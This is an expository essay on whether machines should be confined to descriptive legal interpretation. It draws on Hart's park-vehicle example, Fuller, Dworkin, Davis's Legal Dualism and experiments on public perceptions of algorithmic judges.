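# Should Automated Systems Be Limited to Descriptive Legal Interpretation?

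## What descriptive and normative legal interpretation are

Legal interpretation is determining what a legal text means, usually so that someone can act on it. Judges interpret the law when they decide cases, lawyers when they advise clients, officials when they issue permits or fines, and other people when they try to work out what the law allows them to do. Computers now do some of this work. Some programs predict how courts will rule, and chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) answer questions about statutes and contracts.

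Some legal scholars welcome automated systems for descriptive interpretation but resist them for normative interpretation. Descriptive interpretation states what people take a rule to mean, or predicts how courts or officials will read it, without judging which reading is best. Normative interpretation chooses the reading that people ought to adopt, based at least partly on a value judgement about what is good, right, fair or reasonable. The proposal is to limit automated systems to descriptive interpretation. Whether this makes sense depends a good deal on whether anyone can distinguish the two in practice. Telling them apart requires a few concepts from legal theory, most of which lawyers teach using the example of a sign banning vehicles from a park.

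### Facts, meaning and application

Suppose a sign at a park gate reads "No vehicles in the park", and a woman rides in on an electric scooter. To fine her, an officer has to find some facts (she was riding, the scooter had a motor, she was past the gate). He also has to interpret the rule by deciding whether "vehicle" includes electric scooters. Then he has to apply the rule, as interpreted, to those facts.

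Duarte's *Legal Reasoning and Interpretation* analyzes a very similar scooter case as a syllogism, in which the legal norm and the facts are the premises and the legal effect is the conclusion. On her account, the syllogism tests whether a norm applies but gives no method for finding the answer. The difficulty is in establishing the premises, which depend on each other. The scooter's top speed matters only if the meaning of "vehicle" depends partly on speed, and nobody would have asked what "vehicle" means if the woman had arrived on foot.

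Older legal software illustrates the difference between interpreting a rule and applying it. Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, describe an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules that people have typed in. Its one rule is that a thing is prohibited in the park if it is a vehicle. If a man asks whether he may bring his racing bike, the program cannot answer, because nothing in it connects bicycles with vehicles. A person has to interpret the rule before the program can apply it. Either the man decides whether his bike is a vehicle when the program prompts him, or the program's builder adds a second rule beforehand that bicycles are vehicles.

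Lawyers also use the word "interpretation" in a narrow and a broad sense. Janeček and Sartor explain that in the narrow sense, interpretation begins only where there is doubt, so keeping a delivery van out of the park requires only understanding the rule. In the broad sense, interpretation is any attempt to determine the meaning of a legal text. The broad sense suits a discussion of machines better, because a program that reads a clear rule correctly has still given it a meaning.

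### Four kinds of claim about one scooter

Davis, who teaches law at the University of San Francisco, is a leading proponent of limiting what machines interpret. *Law Without Mind* (Davis, 2018) sorts the claims an interpreter can make into descriptive, predictive, persuasive and substantive ones. The scooter example can illustrate all four.

A descriptive claim reports the state of the law, for example that the park's regulations do not define "vehicle", that no court has ruled on scooters, or that the text is compatible with two readings. Claims about how a word is used are also descriptive. Janeček and Sartor suggest that taking "vehicle" to include electric scooters may simply follow the word's most immediate meaning, while adding kick-scooters would stretch that meaning and leaving out electric ones would narrow it.

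A predictive claim is about how somebody will rule, for example that there is a seven in ten chance the local magistrate will uphold the fine. A good prediction can draw on facts that nobody would offer as a legal reason, such as the magistrate's known irritation with scooters.

In a persuasive claim, the interpreter frames the law to win over a particular listener. Davis thinks this involves a kind of prediction about how the listener will respond. For example, the rider's lawyer may notice that this magistrate is receptive to arguments about clean transport and lead with one, whatever she thinks of it herself.

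A substantive claim states which reading the interpreter judges best. An interpreter might claim, for instance, that the ban ought to cover electric scooters because it exists to protect pedestrians, fast scooters endanger them, and their safety matters more than the rider's convenience. The last of these reasons is a value judgement, which the interpreter endorses by making the claim.

Describing and predicting are descriptive interpretation, and giving the best reading is normative. Persuasion is harder to classify, because working out what will persuade is prediction, but the resulting argument is worded as a substantive claim. "The ban ought to cover scooters" could be a sincere judgement, an advocate's tactic or a paraphrase of last year's ruling, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

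Janeček and Sartor reprint an exchange that shows this difficulty. They asked a chatbot, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, how to interpret "vehicle" in the park rule and whether it covers bicycles and children's bikes. The answer gave a broad reading if the aim is to protect pedestrians, and a reading limited to motor vehicles if the aim is to cut noise or fumes. Many parks, according to the answer, informally tolerate small children on bikes. The answer also included a rule of thumb that anyone who wants the safest reading should assume that all bicycles are prohibited. Most of this is description. The rule of thumb looks like a recommendation of one reading, but it could also be advice on how to avoid a fine, which would make it closer to a prediction.

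Davis makes the same distinction between kinds of claims about morality. A person who reports that most people in town think the fine is unfair, or predicts that they will, is making a claim about social facts. A substantive moral judgement is about what is in fact right or wrong. Even an accurate survey of moral opinion does not commit the surveyor to any of the opinions in it.

### Rules, standards and open texture

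A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule in the strict sense, because facts stated in advance fix the outcome. A camera can establish those facts, and the legislature already weighed speed against danger when it picked the number. A duty to drive with due care is a standard, which leaves an assessment to whoever applies it. Driving at 40 may be careless past a school in the rain and fine on an empty road at noon. The driver, the officer and later the court each have to decide what a reasonable driver would have done, and "reasonable" is a value word. Engineers run into this difference early when they try to write traffic law in a form that a car's software can apply.

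The ban in the park has the form of a rule, since it attaches a result to a fact (being a vehicle), but it is unclear whether the ban covers the scooter. Legal philosophers call this open texture, meaning that it is unsettled whether a term such as "vehicle" or "reasonable" applies in some cases. Standards also have easy cases. A driver who reads a novel at the wheel, for example, is clearly not taking due care. Rules and standards therefore differ partly in degree. A machine that applied only rules would still face doubtful cases at their edges, and many of the cases it would face under a standard would be easy.

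### Who may leave the law unsettled

A legal question is indeterminate when the authoritative sources, such as statutes and precedents, are compatible with more than one answer. Open texture and ambiguous grammar can both cause this. Janeček and Sartor discuss the sentence "Individuals with a degree in law and in computing may apply", which leaves unclear whether an applicant needs both degrees. Doubt can also arise when the words are clear enough but the result would be undesirable or would not match what the legislators plausibly intended. According to Davis, most legal theorists since the Legal Realists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries have accepted that law is significantly indeterminate, and they now argue mainly about how much.

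Indeterminacy is different from discretion, which is the legal power to choose among several lawful outcomes. An officer may be certain that a scooter is a vehicle and still have the power to let the rider off with a warning.

Davis argues that how an interpreter should handle indeterminacy depends on why she is interpreting. Someone who describes the law can leave the indeterminacy unresolved, setting out the available readings and explaining how each fits the sources. Where reasonable people sincerely disagree, giving only her favourite reading would make her description worse. Someone with money at stake can also leave it unresolved. A firm that wants to rent out scooters near the park does best to estimate the probability of each reading and the cost of each outcome, and it would plan badly if it treated one reading as certain.

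The judge in the rider's case has no such freedom, because the woman either owes the fine or does not. Even if the judge sees that two readings are open, she has to choose one. She cannot do so by predicting her own ruling, which would be circular, and Davis doubts that she would be doing her duty if she merely forecast what an appeal court would say. He thinks the choice may require a substantive moral judgement. Legal philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1950s about how often it does and whether the judgement has to be a moral one.

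### Hart, Fuller and Dworkin

The park example comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) argued that people could not communicate rules unless general words had some standard instances that nobody doubts. A car is a standard instance of "vehicle". He used the word "penumbra" for the debatable cases around this core of settled meaning, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. These cases cannot be classified by logic, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding.

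Hart also described a bad way for a judge to decide, which is to pick out three features of a typical vehicle (it normally travels on land, it can carry a person, it can propel itself) and treat them as decisive in every context. Such a judge must ban an electric toy car and admit a bicycle, whatever the consequences. An electric scooter has all three features, so the judge would ban it too, without considering whether scooters do any harm in a park.

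Hart accepted that sound decisions in the penumbra, where a rule's application is unclear, depend on some idea of what the law ought to be. But he warned against assuming that this "ought" is moral. A poisoner whose victim survives may say that he ought to have given her a second dose. Judges under the Nazi regime could choose sentences intelligently, based on what would best terrorise the public. Once somebody else has fixed the policy behind a rule, what serves that policy is largely a question of fact. Choosing the policy, or trading one against another, is a value judgement, but it need not be a moral one. Barring automated systems from making moral judgements would therefore still allow them to make some value judgements.

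Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied to Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. As Schauer (2008) recounts, Fuller took Hart to mean that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes a rule's core, and he offered a counterexample in which some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the ban on vehicles applies to it. Fuller argued that easy cases are easy because people already have a rough idea of what the rule is for. His second example was a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake when the police arrive. Only the first man slept, but the law was plainly aimed at people like the second.

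If Fuller is right, nobody can read even the core of a rule without some grasp of its purpose. This would only partly undermine the idea of a purely descriptive reading. Fuller wrote that interpreters must know what the drafters thought ought to be, and a person or a program could in principle report that as a fact about the drafters. But he also held that an interpreter helps to create the coherent scheme she is trying to discern, and a report of other people's aims could not replace her contribution.

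Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, gave value judgement a more central role. In Davis's summary, Dworkin's interpreter balances how well a reading fits the existing law against how well it justifies that law, meaning how morally attractive it makes the law. If courts have allowed pushchairs into the park but kept mopeds out, reading the rule as a ban on everything with wheels fails the test of fit. A ban on motors and a ban on anything fast enough to injure both pass, so the choice between them depends on which gives the better reason for keeping people out of a public place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretivist Theories of Law*, Dworkin's standard is the value that actually justifies a practice, whatever the participants believe about it. On his view, then, a reading accepted by every judge could still be mistaken, and a perfect record of how people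 understand the ban would not be enough to establish what it requires.

### Positivism and natural law

These disputes reflect a more general one about what law is. Legal positivists think that what the law is depends ultimately on social facts, such as what legislatures and courts have done. Exclusive positivists say that moral judgement has no part in stating what the law is, though it may guide a legislature, or a judge who makes new law. Inclusive positivists say that social facts can make the law depend partly on morality. If a constitution forbids cruel punishments and officials treat "cruel" as a moral test, morality helps determine the law in that country, but only because of what lawmakers and officials there did.

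Natural law, or non-positivism, is the view that moral judgement is at least sometimes needed to say what the law is. The label is loose enough that Davis applies it to both Dworkin and Fuller, although Fuller focused mainly on values specific to legal systems and Dworkin drew on morality much more broadly. Davis calls his own position Legal Dualism. It holds that which theory applies depends on the purpose for which someone is interpreting the law.

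Being a positivist or a natural lawyer does not by itself settle whether one should accept machine judges. Hart, a positivist, insisted that judges in the penumbra make a choice that the existing rule does not dictate. He only refused to say that the aims behind the choice were already part of the law. Dworkin would say that a judge who chooses well has found the law. On either account, somebody has to choose a reading of "vehicle" for the scooter, and reasons of value will normally guide the choice.

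### What a limit on machines could cover

A limit might allow a machine only to describe and predict, or it might also allow the machine to compose arguments for people to use and prohibit it only from saying which reading is best.

What a system does with its interpretation also matters. A chatbot that tells the rider scooters are probably banned is giving advice, which she can ignore. Software that fines her or rules on her appeal is making a decision. A scooter that reads the park's regulations and cuts its own motor at the gate is acting on its interpretation, possibly before any person has looked at that interpretation. Janeček and Sartor would let language models suggest interpretations and arguments to skilled lawyers, who make the final decision, but they urge extreme caution about systems that act on an interpretation without direct human control. Their caution is about autonomy,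 so it would apply even to a system that only tried to work out the ordinary meaning of a word.

The question therefore has two parts. The first is which of the four tasks (describing, predicting, persuading and giving the best reading), if any, machines should be barred from doing. The second is whether the bar should apply when a machine advises, when it decides, or only when it acts.

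## Why many people want machines kept to factual tasks

Many people would let a computer look up the law for them but would not want one to judge them. Their reasons are easy to confuse, but they support quite different limits on what machines may do. Some of these reasons have little to do with the difference between describing the law and evaluating it.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, and John McCarthy, an artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford, had an early version of this dispute in 1976. Weizenbaum had published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book about what people should and should not hand over to computers. In it he attributed to McCarthy the question of what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. If judging is a matter of knowledge, as the question implies, and everything a judge knows could be written down, then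 a programmer could apparently supply it all and the machine could do the job.

Weizenbaum argued that a computer's intelligence must remain alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs, because a computer gets its knowledge of the world through experiences unlike a person's. This objection did not depend on computers being too stupid to judge. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, written after McCarthy gave his book a hostile review, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. He also thought it wrong to argue that computers cannot do something merely because nobody yet knows how to make them do it.

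Weizenbaum also argued that there are tasks people should not give to computers, whatever computers can do. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn't do*, lists law cases among his examples, along with psychotherapy and battlefield planning. He defended the psychotherapy example against McCarthy, who, by Weizenbaum's account, could not see what was wrong with a program that practised therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what was lost in the process. He feared that patients who confided in a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects. He thought that many surgeons, after years of cutting and sewing, came to see their patients, and eventually themselves, in a similarly narrow way.

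Weizenbaum's objection to machine therapy is about how people see themselves when a machine deals with them, and it could extend to courts. A defendant might get from a program exactly the sentence a good judge would have given and still feel that the court had processed him. But he might feel the same if the program had only determined how fast he was driving, so the objection would also apply to a machine that only found facts.

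### Five different objections

People who dislike the idea of machine judges may have any of at least five objections in mind.

One reason people give is that machines do not understand anything. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) gives the example of a program that could produce perfect sentences in Chinese by learning which words tend to occur together, without knowing what any of them means. The paper also cites a 2017 experiment in which the accuracy of some reading programs fell from over 75 per cent to 7 per cent when researchers added ungrammatical distractors to passages of text. Those programs predate today's large language models, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems. The objection also counts against using machines for some descriptive tasks, which most of its supporters would allow. A program with no idea what "vehicle" means might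 still predict a magistrate's rulings, because a prediction needs only a reliable pattern, but it would be in a poor position to do the descriptive work of explaining what the park rule means.

Another complaint is that machines lack feeling. A program might work out all the consequences of ten years in prison and not care about any of them. Davis suggests that a computer would perhaps need something close to subjective experience, including emotions and empathy, to develop its own moral judgement. He adds that this might not help, since a machine's experience could lead it to moral views that people find unacceptable. In a later article, *Robojudges*, he distinguishes instrumental reasoning (how best to achieve a given objective) from purposive reasoning (which objectives to pursue), and asks whether a machine would need conscious experiences like ours to be reliable at either. The complaint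 about feeling fits a limit on normative interpretation rather well, because sympathy seems unnecessary for reporting what courts have decided about scooters but may well matter in weighing a pedestrian's safety against a rider's convenience.

Critics also complain that machines apply rules too rigidly, like Hart's judge who bans the toy car, but people also like this rigidity. Chen and colleagues note that people tend to think of algorithms, perhaps incorrectly, as bound by rules and therefore less capricious than humans. They quote the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato, who speculated in 1977 that the law might seem more impartial to the public if computers replaced judges, whom many people suspect of prejudice. Whether rigidity is a fault depends largely on whether the machine applies a rule, such as a speed limit, or a standard, such as due care.

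People also object that a machine cannot answer for its decisions, since blame and disgrace mean nothing to it. This counts against letting machines make decisions on their own. The objection is weaker when a machine advises a judge, because the judge who adopts the advice can answer for it.

The last objection is that machines are unfit to judge people even if they would judge well. Davis raises it in a footnote, where he compares judging with voting. He suggests that we might refuse to let an AI system vote both because of how it might vote and because it is not the sort of being that should have that role in a democratic society. Improving the machine's performance could not answer this objection, and neither could limiting it to factual tasks, since someone who holds this view could object just as strongly to a machine that convicted people on facts nobody disputed.

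Only the complaint about feeling leads even somewhat directly to the proposal that machines should describe and predict the law but not evaluate it. The other complaints are reasons to bar machines from some descriptive work as well, or to bar them from deciding cases but still let them recommend a reading.

### Judges as umpires

At his 2005 US Senate confirmation hearing for Chief Justice, John Roberts compared judges to baseball umpires. He said his job was "to call balls and strikes and not to pitch or bat". A pitch that the batter lets past is a strike if it passed through an area called the strike zone, and normally a ball if it did not. Roberts was promising to decide cases without an agenda. Davis warns against reading too much into a metaphor, but takes this one as a sign that Roberts is a legal positivist, possibly an exclusive one.

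If this is what judges do, Davis then asks, why should a computer not do it instead? When he was writing in 2018, television networks already used computers to check umpires' calls, and professional tennis used them for line calls. He attributes the human umpire's survival to "some sort of bathetic nostalgia for tradition", which is harmless in entertainment. A robot pitcher might be better than a human one, but it would ruin the game. In court, however, he does not think nostalgia is a good enough reason to accept avoidable mistakes. If interpreting the law is only computation, and computers are better at it, we may have a moral obligation to let them take over.

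Comparing judges to umpires who only call balls and strikes is an awkward way to defend human judges. A judge who argues convincingly that she imposes no values of her own weakens the case for having a human do her job. She could still object that machines are unfit to judge people at all, but that objection doesn't depend on the umpire comparison.

It is also doubtful that calling strikes is purely factual. The rule that Davis quotes puts the top of the strike zone halfway between the batter's shoulders and the top of his uniform pants, and the bottom at the hollow beneath his kneecap, measured from his stance as he prepares to swing. Batters crouch and move, so somebody has to decide which moment counts before a machine can measure the zone. Davis concedes that one could argue umpires make value judgements, but he sets the point aside because he is interested in what Roberts meant. Even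 for a task this close to pure measurement, Major League Baseball has not fully replaced its umpires. In the 2026 season a human umpire still called each pitch, and players could appeal a limited number of calls to a camera system, whose decision was final.

### What people think of machine judges

If people wanted machines kept to factual tasks specifically, they should mind a machine judge much less when a case depends on a question of fact. In a relevant experiment, Chen and colleagues recruited 1,710 people in September 2020, sampled to be representative of the US population, and gave each of them one story about a 25-year-old named John Smith. In one version, John wants a refund for a 2,500-dollar camera, and the dispute is about whether the lens has a smudge that discolours his photographs. In another, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third,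 he faces five to fifteen years in prison after pleading guilty to manslaughter. He had waved a gun at a bank teller during a robbery, and she died of a heart attack.

John loses in every version of the stories. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning behind the result. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. In the bail story, for example, they said that both the judge and the algorithm predicted risk very accurately. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure on a scale from 1 to 7.

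On average, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.466 points lower than the human's. The gap was about 0.35 points in the factual dispute about the camera, 0.41 in the bail case and 0.56 in the manslaughter sentencing. The differences between the stories were not statistically significant, though their order is what one would expect if people objected mainly to machines making moral evaluations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the type of decision-maker mattered no more in the sentencing case than in the camera dispute.

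That conclusion is a little stronger than the data allow. Given the reported standard error, the gap in the sentencing case could be up to about 0.65 points wider than in the camera case, or up to about 0.25 points narrower. A sample of this size could easily have missed a real difference between factual and moral cases. The stakes also differ between the stories (2,500 dollars against ten years of someone's life), so even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to values alone. The experiment does show that people rated the machine lower in the camera case, which concerned a smudge on a lens and required no moral judgement.

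Whether a task seems factual also depends on how someone describes it. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 article by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, who found that people trusted algorithms more when the researchers emphasised the quantitative approach to a task. In some studies of traffic control and university admissions, however, people preferred automated decisions to purely human ones.

Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in March 2021 with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The gap was 0.578 points. This time they also looked for its causes by asking participants how accurate and thorough they thought the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to voice his arguments. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29 per cent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent, beliefs about understanding John's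 perspective for 12 per cent, and beliefs about whether he would feel heard for only 2 per cent.

These percentages depend on the assumption that, apart from general trust in legal authorities, which the analysis adjusts for, nothing about the participants influenced both their beliefs about the decision-maker and their fairness ratings. That is a strong assumption, and the researchers could not test it. If the percentages are roughly right, the belief that machines do the job worse explains more of the public's unease than the objections about understanding and feeling do. Participants held that belief even though the story had described the algorithm as very accurate. The four factors leave nearly 30 per cent of the gap unexplained. Some of that might come from people who think a machine is unfit to judge however accurate it is, but the researchers did not ask about this.

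In the second experiment, a hearing raised participants' fairness ratings by 0.287 points on average, and reasoning that people could follow raised them by 0.295. Neither effect differed clearly between the human judge and the algorithm, even though in the algorithm's hearing the person being judged spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. Together, the two features raised the algorithm's rating nearly to that of a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It would matter in practice where courts lack the resources to give everyone a hearing before a person. But people still preferred a human, since a human judge who also held a hearing was still rated fairer than the algorithm.

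Human sign-off came closer to doing so. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two further experiments with 7,651 participants, adding a third procedure in which a human reviews an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. The fairness gap disappeared, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. It closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check could make a badly flawed algorithm look legitimate.

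Participants generally did not mind a judge approving a recommended sentence with little review, even though this leaves the weighing of blame and hardship to the machine. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public wants people to make the value judgements. Participants seem to have cared more about who formally decides than about who does the evaluating. A rule that let machines recommend sentences but never impose them would fit these attitudes better than a limit to descriptive interpretation.

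### What unease can prove

Davis argues for Legal Dualism, his view that interpreters need moral judgement when they look to the law for moral guidance but not when they describe or predict it. He suggests that we may have a strong intuition that some legal interpretation should be left to humans. Legal Dualism can explain that intuition if machines cannot make moral judgements, and Davis counts this as a reason to endorse the theory.

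He uses the theory to justify the intuition and the intuition to support the theory, which looks circular but need not undermine the argument. Philosophers often adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Davis mentions this method, called reflective equilibrium, in connection with moral reasoning. A theory gains some support from making sense of a judgement people already had good reason to trust. How much depends on whether the judgement is trustworthy and whether a rival theory would explain it equally well.

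Legal Dualism is only one of several possible explanations for this preference. People might dislike machine judges because they think machines make more mistakes, and Chen and colleagues have some evidence for that. They might share Davis's own view, given in a footnote, that a machine is the wrong sort of being for the role. A strict positivist could accept that view without changing her mind about what law is. Or they might simply be used to human judges. None of these explanations requires moral judgement to be part of saying what the law is. Legal Dualism also doesn't explain why people objected to a machine deciding whether a lens is smudged.

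Davis's treatment of umpires makes the difficulty worse. He regards the wish to keep human umpires as nostalgia, but the wish to keep human judges as possible evidence about the nature of law. The obvious distinction is that judges make moral judgements and umpires do not, but Legal Dualism is supposed to establish that judges must make moral judgements when they interpret the law. If Davis can show this on other grounds, he hardly needs the intuition. If he cannot, it is unclear why the preference for human judges should count for more than the one for human umpires. The intuition is probably best treated as a reason to look for an argument.

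Unease might also fade as people get used to machines. The National Center for State Courts (2023), an American organisation that works with courts, speculated that people who rely on search engines may come to accept AI for the initial search for information in a case. This search would be one of the least controversial jobs a machine could do in court. The 2026 experiments still found a gap between human and machine judges. To learn whether experience narrows it, researchers would have to spend several years following people who deal with automated decisions.

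If people's unease about machine judges faded, the reason would still be unclear. They might have been prejudiced against machines and got over it. Weizenbaum could have offered another explanation, because the surgeons he described had also stopped noticing anything wrong. On his view, people who no longer minded a machine judge might have come to see themselves as the machine's objects, and their comfort would be part of the harm.

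## The argument from moral judgement in law

Davis also has an argument that does not depend on anyone's intuitions about machine judges. In *Law Without Mind* he sets out four propositions, which he introduces with the words "Let us assume". Slightly shortened, they are:

1. On many legal issues, the law is indeterminate enough to allow more than one interpretation.
2. Judges, and some other interpreters, should look to the law for moral guidance.
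3. When they do, and the law is indeterminate without moral judgement, they should use substantive moral judgement to settle what it requires.
4. AI cannot make substantive moral judgements, and needs people to choose the ultimate ends it pursues.

If all four are true, he concludes, people should interpret the law wherever it is a source of moral guidance and is indeterminate without moral judgement. In the scooter case, the sources allow the magistrate to read "vehicle" either way, she has a duty to follow the law, and she has to rule. She therefore has to judge whether a pedestrian's safety matters more than a rider's convenience. A machine could not make that judgement, so it should not replace her.

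### What Davis argues for and what he assumes

Davis supports these propositions very unevenly. For indeterminacy, he relies on broad agreement among legal theorists. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how many cases the argument covers. If the legal sources settle nearly every parking fine, for example, machines could decide nearly all of them, and the argument would justify reserving only the rest for human judges.

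Davis argues hardest for the claim that some interpreters should look to the law for moral guidance. He is arguing against the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who wrote in 1897 that by the law he meant predictions of how courts will rule, "and nothing more pretentious". Holmes suggested looking at the law as a bad man would, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. If the law were only a set of such predictions, a machine that predicted rulings well would know as much law as anyone could. Davis repeats a standard reply, that murder does not become legal when the killer leaves too little evidence for a conviction. He adds that judges swear an oath to follow the law, that people would hardly let judges imprison others for decades if the law did not bind them, and that a litigant has a special complaint when a ruling is lawless as well as unfavourable.

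Davis is less sure about lawyers. Scholars of legal ethics disagree about whether a lawyer must form an independent view of the law or may argue whatever suits the client. Davis thinks the case for an independent view is particularly strong where advice affects people long before a court can check it, as with advice to makers of self-driving cars.

The step from moral guidance to moral judgement needs more support. Someone who has to act on an unclear rule must choose one reading, but it does not follow that the choice requires a moral judgement. Many legal systems require courts to read an unclear criminal provision in the defendant's favour. A magistrate could apply that convention to the rider without weighing safety against convenience. Davis would probably reply that adopting the convention took a moral judgement, as he says of a similar proposal to adopt the most common reading. But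 in that case lawmakers made the judgement once, in advance, and a machine could apply the convention.

Davis accepts something like this when he discusses normative positivism, a theory he tentatively attributes to US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia. It holds that there are good moral reasons for judges to keep their own moral judgement out of the law. Davis says the people who program a machine could make that one foundational judgement, and machines would then have about as much scope as they do under exclusive positivism. Conventions do not cover every unclear rule, so some cases would still need moral judgement, but fewer than his argument suggests.

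He gives reasons to doubt that machines can make moral judgements, but no proof, and he says he is not trying to resolve the question. One reason is that programmers have no agreed principles to build in. He cites a 2009 survey in which 26 per cent of philosophy faculty favoured theories based on duty, 24 per cent theories based on consequences and 18 per cent theories based on virtue, while the rest preferred something else. He admits in a footnote that this disagreement is a problem for people too, and that they get round it partly by electing representatives and appointing judges. Another reason is that AI had not learned to make arguments that would persuade a moral philosopher, but he wrote this before large language models were widely used.

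Davis mostly writes that machines "may" be unable to make moral judgements, so the 2018 article supports only the conclusion that people may have to keep some interpretation for themselves. He generally states his conclusion about that cautiously, though the four propositions look firmer on their own.

### Hart's circularity objection

A machine that could not make moral judgements might still predict them, and so rule as a good human judge probably would. This may seem nearly as good as making the judgements itself. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart objected to an earlier, related idea, Holmes's definition of law as predictions of what courts will do.

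Suppose the magistrate took that definition literally. To find out what the law requires of scooter riders, she would have to predict what the court will do. But she is the court, so she would be predicting her own decision, which depends on what she concludes the law requires. The definition therefore cannot help her reach a ruling. The rider's lawyer can use it because he is predicting someone else's behaviour.

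A machine judge could escape part of the circle in the same way because, as Davis points out, it would be predicting the moral judgements of human judges and not its own. Holmes did not have this partial answer to Hart. Davis thinks two obstacles remain. The first is that moral judgements depend heavily on their setting, so the machine would need many human rulings on closely related questions. If machines replaced human judges entirely, there would be no new human rulings, and the old ones would become less and less relevant. The machine could learn from other machines' rulings, but that comes close to restoring Hart's circle. The second obstacle is that judges' rulings also reflect caution, mental shortcuts and prejudice. A machine meant to copy only the moral part would have to identify it, and Davis doubts that anything could do this without making moral judgements of its own.

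A court system could avoid running out of human rulings by leaving a share of cases to human judges. Separating moral reasons from other reasons is harder. A magistrate who reads old judgments also has to separate them, but she is allowed to use her own moral judgement to do it.

Even a very good prediction does not settle how it should be used. Suppose a system estimates a 60 per cent chance that a conscientious judge would fine the rider. Somebody has to decide whether the machine should simply follow the likelier outcome. Davis argues that this is a moral question, since a reading may be common only because judges share a mistake or a prejudice. He seems right, but a legislature could answer the question once for the whole system, much as it could adopt a convention for unclear criminal provisions.

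### What each theory of law leaves to machines

Legal Dualism is meant to end the dispute between positivists and natural lawyers by applying each theory to a different task. Positivism covers description and prediction, while natural law covers interpretation for moral guidance, which often, and perhaps always, requires moral judgement. Davis doesn't give his full case for Legal Dualism in *Law Without Mind*, but uses it to work out how much of this work machines could do, assuming that they will surpass people at describing and predicting but will never make moral judgements. The table compares the main theories on that assumption.

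| Theory | When stating the law takes moral judgement | What machines could do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive positivism | Never | State what the law is in every case | Make new law, and perhaps apply existing law |
| Inclusive positivism | Where social facts have made morality part of the law | State the rest of the law and frame the moral questions | Answer those moral questions |
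| Dworkin's theory | When choosing among readings that fit | Assess how well each reading fits the existing law | Assess how well each reading justifies it |
| Legal Dualism | When the interpreter seeks moral guidance | Describe and predict the law | Interpret as judges, and sometimes as lawyers |

Davis imagines that, under either kind of positivism, human judges could end up with something like the role of today's juries, answering narrow questions inside a system that machines mostly run. If the law banned cruel punishments, an exclusive positivist would let the machine report all the law on cruelty. But if officials treat whether a punishment is cruel as a moral question, an inclusive positivist would need a person to answer it before anyone could say what the law is.

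The division of labour under Dworkin's theory is less clean than it looks in the table. The later article *Artificial Wisdom?* (Davis, 2019) explains that judgements of fit and justification are "nested". Before comparing readings of a statute, a judge has to decide how much weight to give to its wording, its history and the justice of the result, and that decision already involves both kinds of judgement. A machine assigned only to measure fit would therefore need someone to tell it beforehand what counts towards fit.

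Legal Dualism is unusual in making the machine's permitted role depend on the asker's purpose. Suppose the rider asks a chatbot, "Does the ban cover my scooter?" She may want to know her chances of a fine, which a machine can tell her. But if she wants to obey the law because she thinks she ought to, a full answer to the same question could require moral judgement. This hardly matters in court, because a judge's purpose is fixed by her role. For advice, a workable rule might let the machine set out the readings with the reasons for each and leave the rider to choose, since she can make the moral judgement herself.

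### Saying what the law is and deciding a case

Davis shows in the 2019 article that exclusive positivism is a weaker objection to the argument than it may seem. Exclusive positivists hold that nobody needs moral judgement to say what the law is, but prominent ones accept that judges make moral judgements in their work. They deny only that these judgements are part of the law.

Joseph Raz, one of these positivists, compared morality with foreign law. British rules may require a British court to decide a dispute under Polish law, but this does not make Polish law part of British law. Similarly, Raz thought, the law can require a judge to apply moral standards without making those standards part of the law. Scott Shapiro, another exclusive positivist, sees law as a kind of plan that lets people get on with their lives despite their moral disagreements. On his view, using moral judgement to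 work out what the plan requires would defeat its purpose. But he accepts that a judge may need moral judgement to apply terms such as "unreasonable" and "unconscionable", or to decide a case that the plan does not cover.

Suppose a judge finds that a driver who did 40 past a school in the rain was careless. A Legal Dualist would say that she made a moral judgement in saying what the law requires. Raz would say that the law required her to apply a standard of reasonable care and that she then applied it. Both accounts have her making the same judgement at the same point in the case, so if machines can't make such judgements, a person must make them there on either account.

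This helps the argument for human judges, because the argument doesn't depend on Legal Dualism. It also makes Legal Dualism less important than Davis suggested in 2018, when he presented jurisprudence as the way to find the machine's limits. If nearly every school of legal thought accepts that deciding cases takes moral judgement, the limit should apply to deciding cases, and the theories differ mainly about what to call the judge's contribution. On an exclusive positivist's view, a machine could write a complete statement of the law on careful driving, including the fact that the law leaves the rest to the judge.

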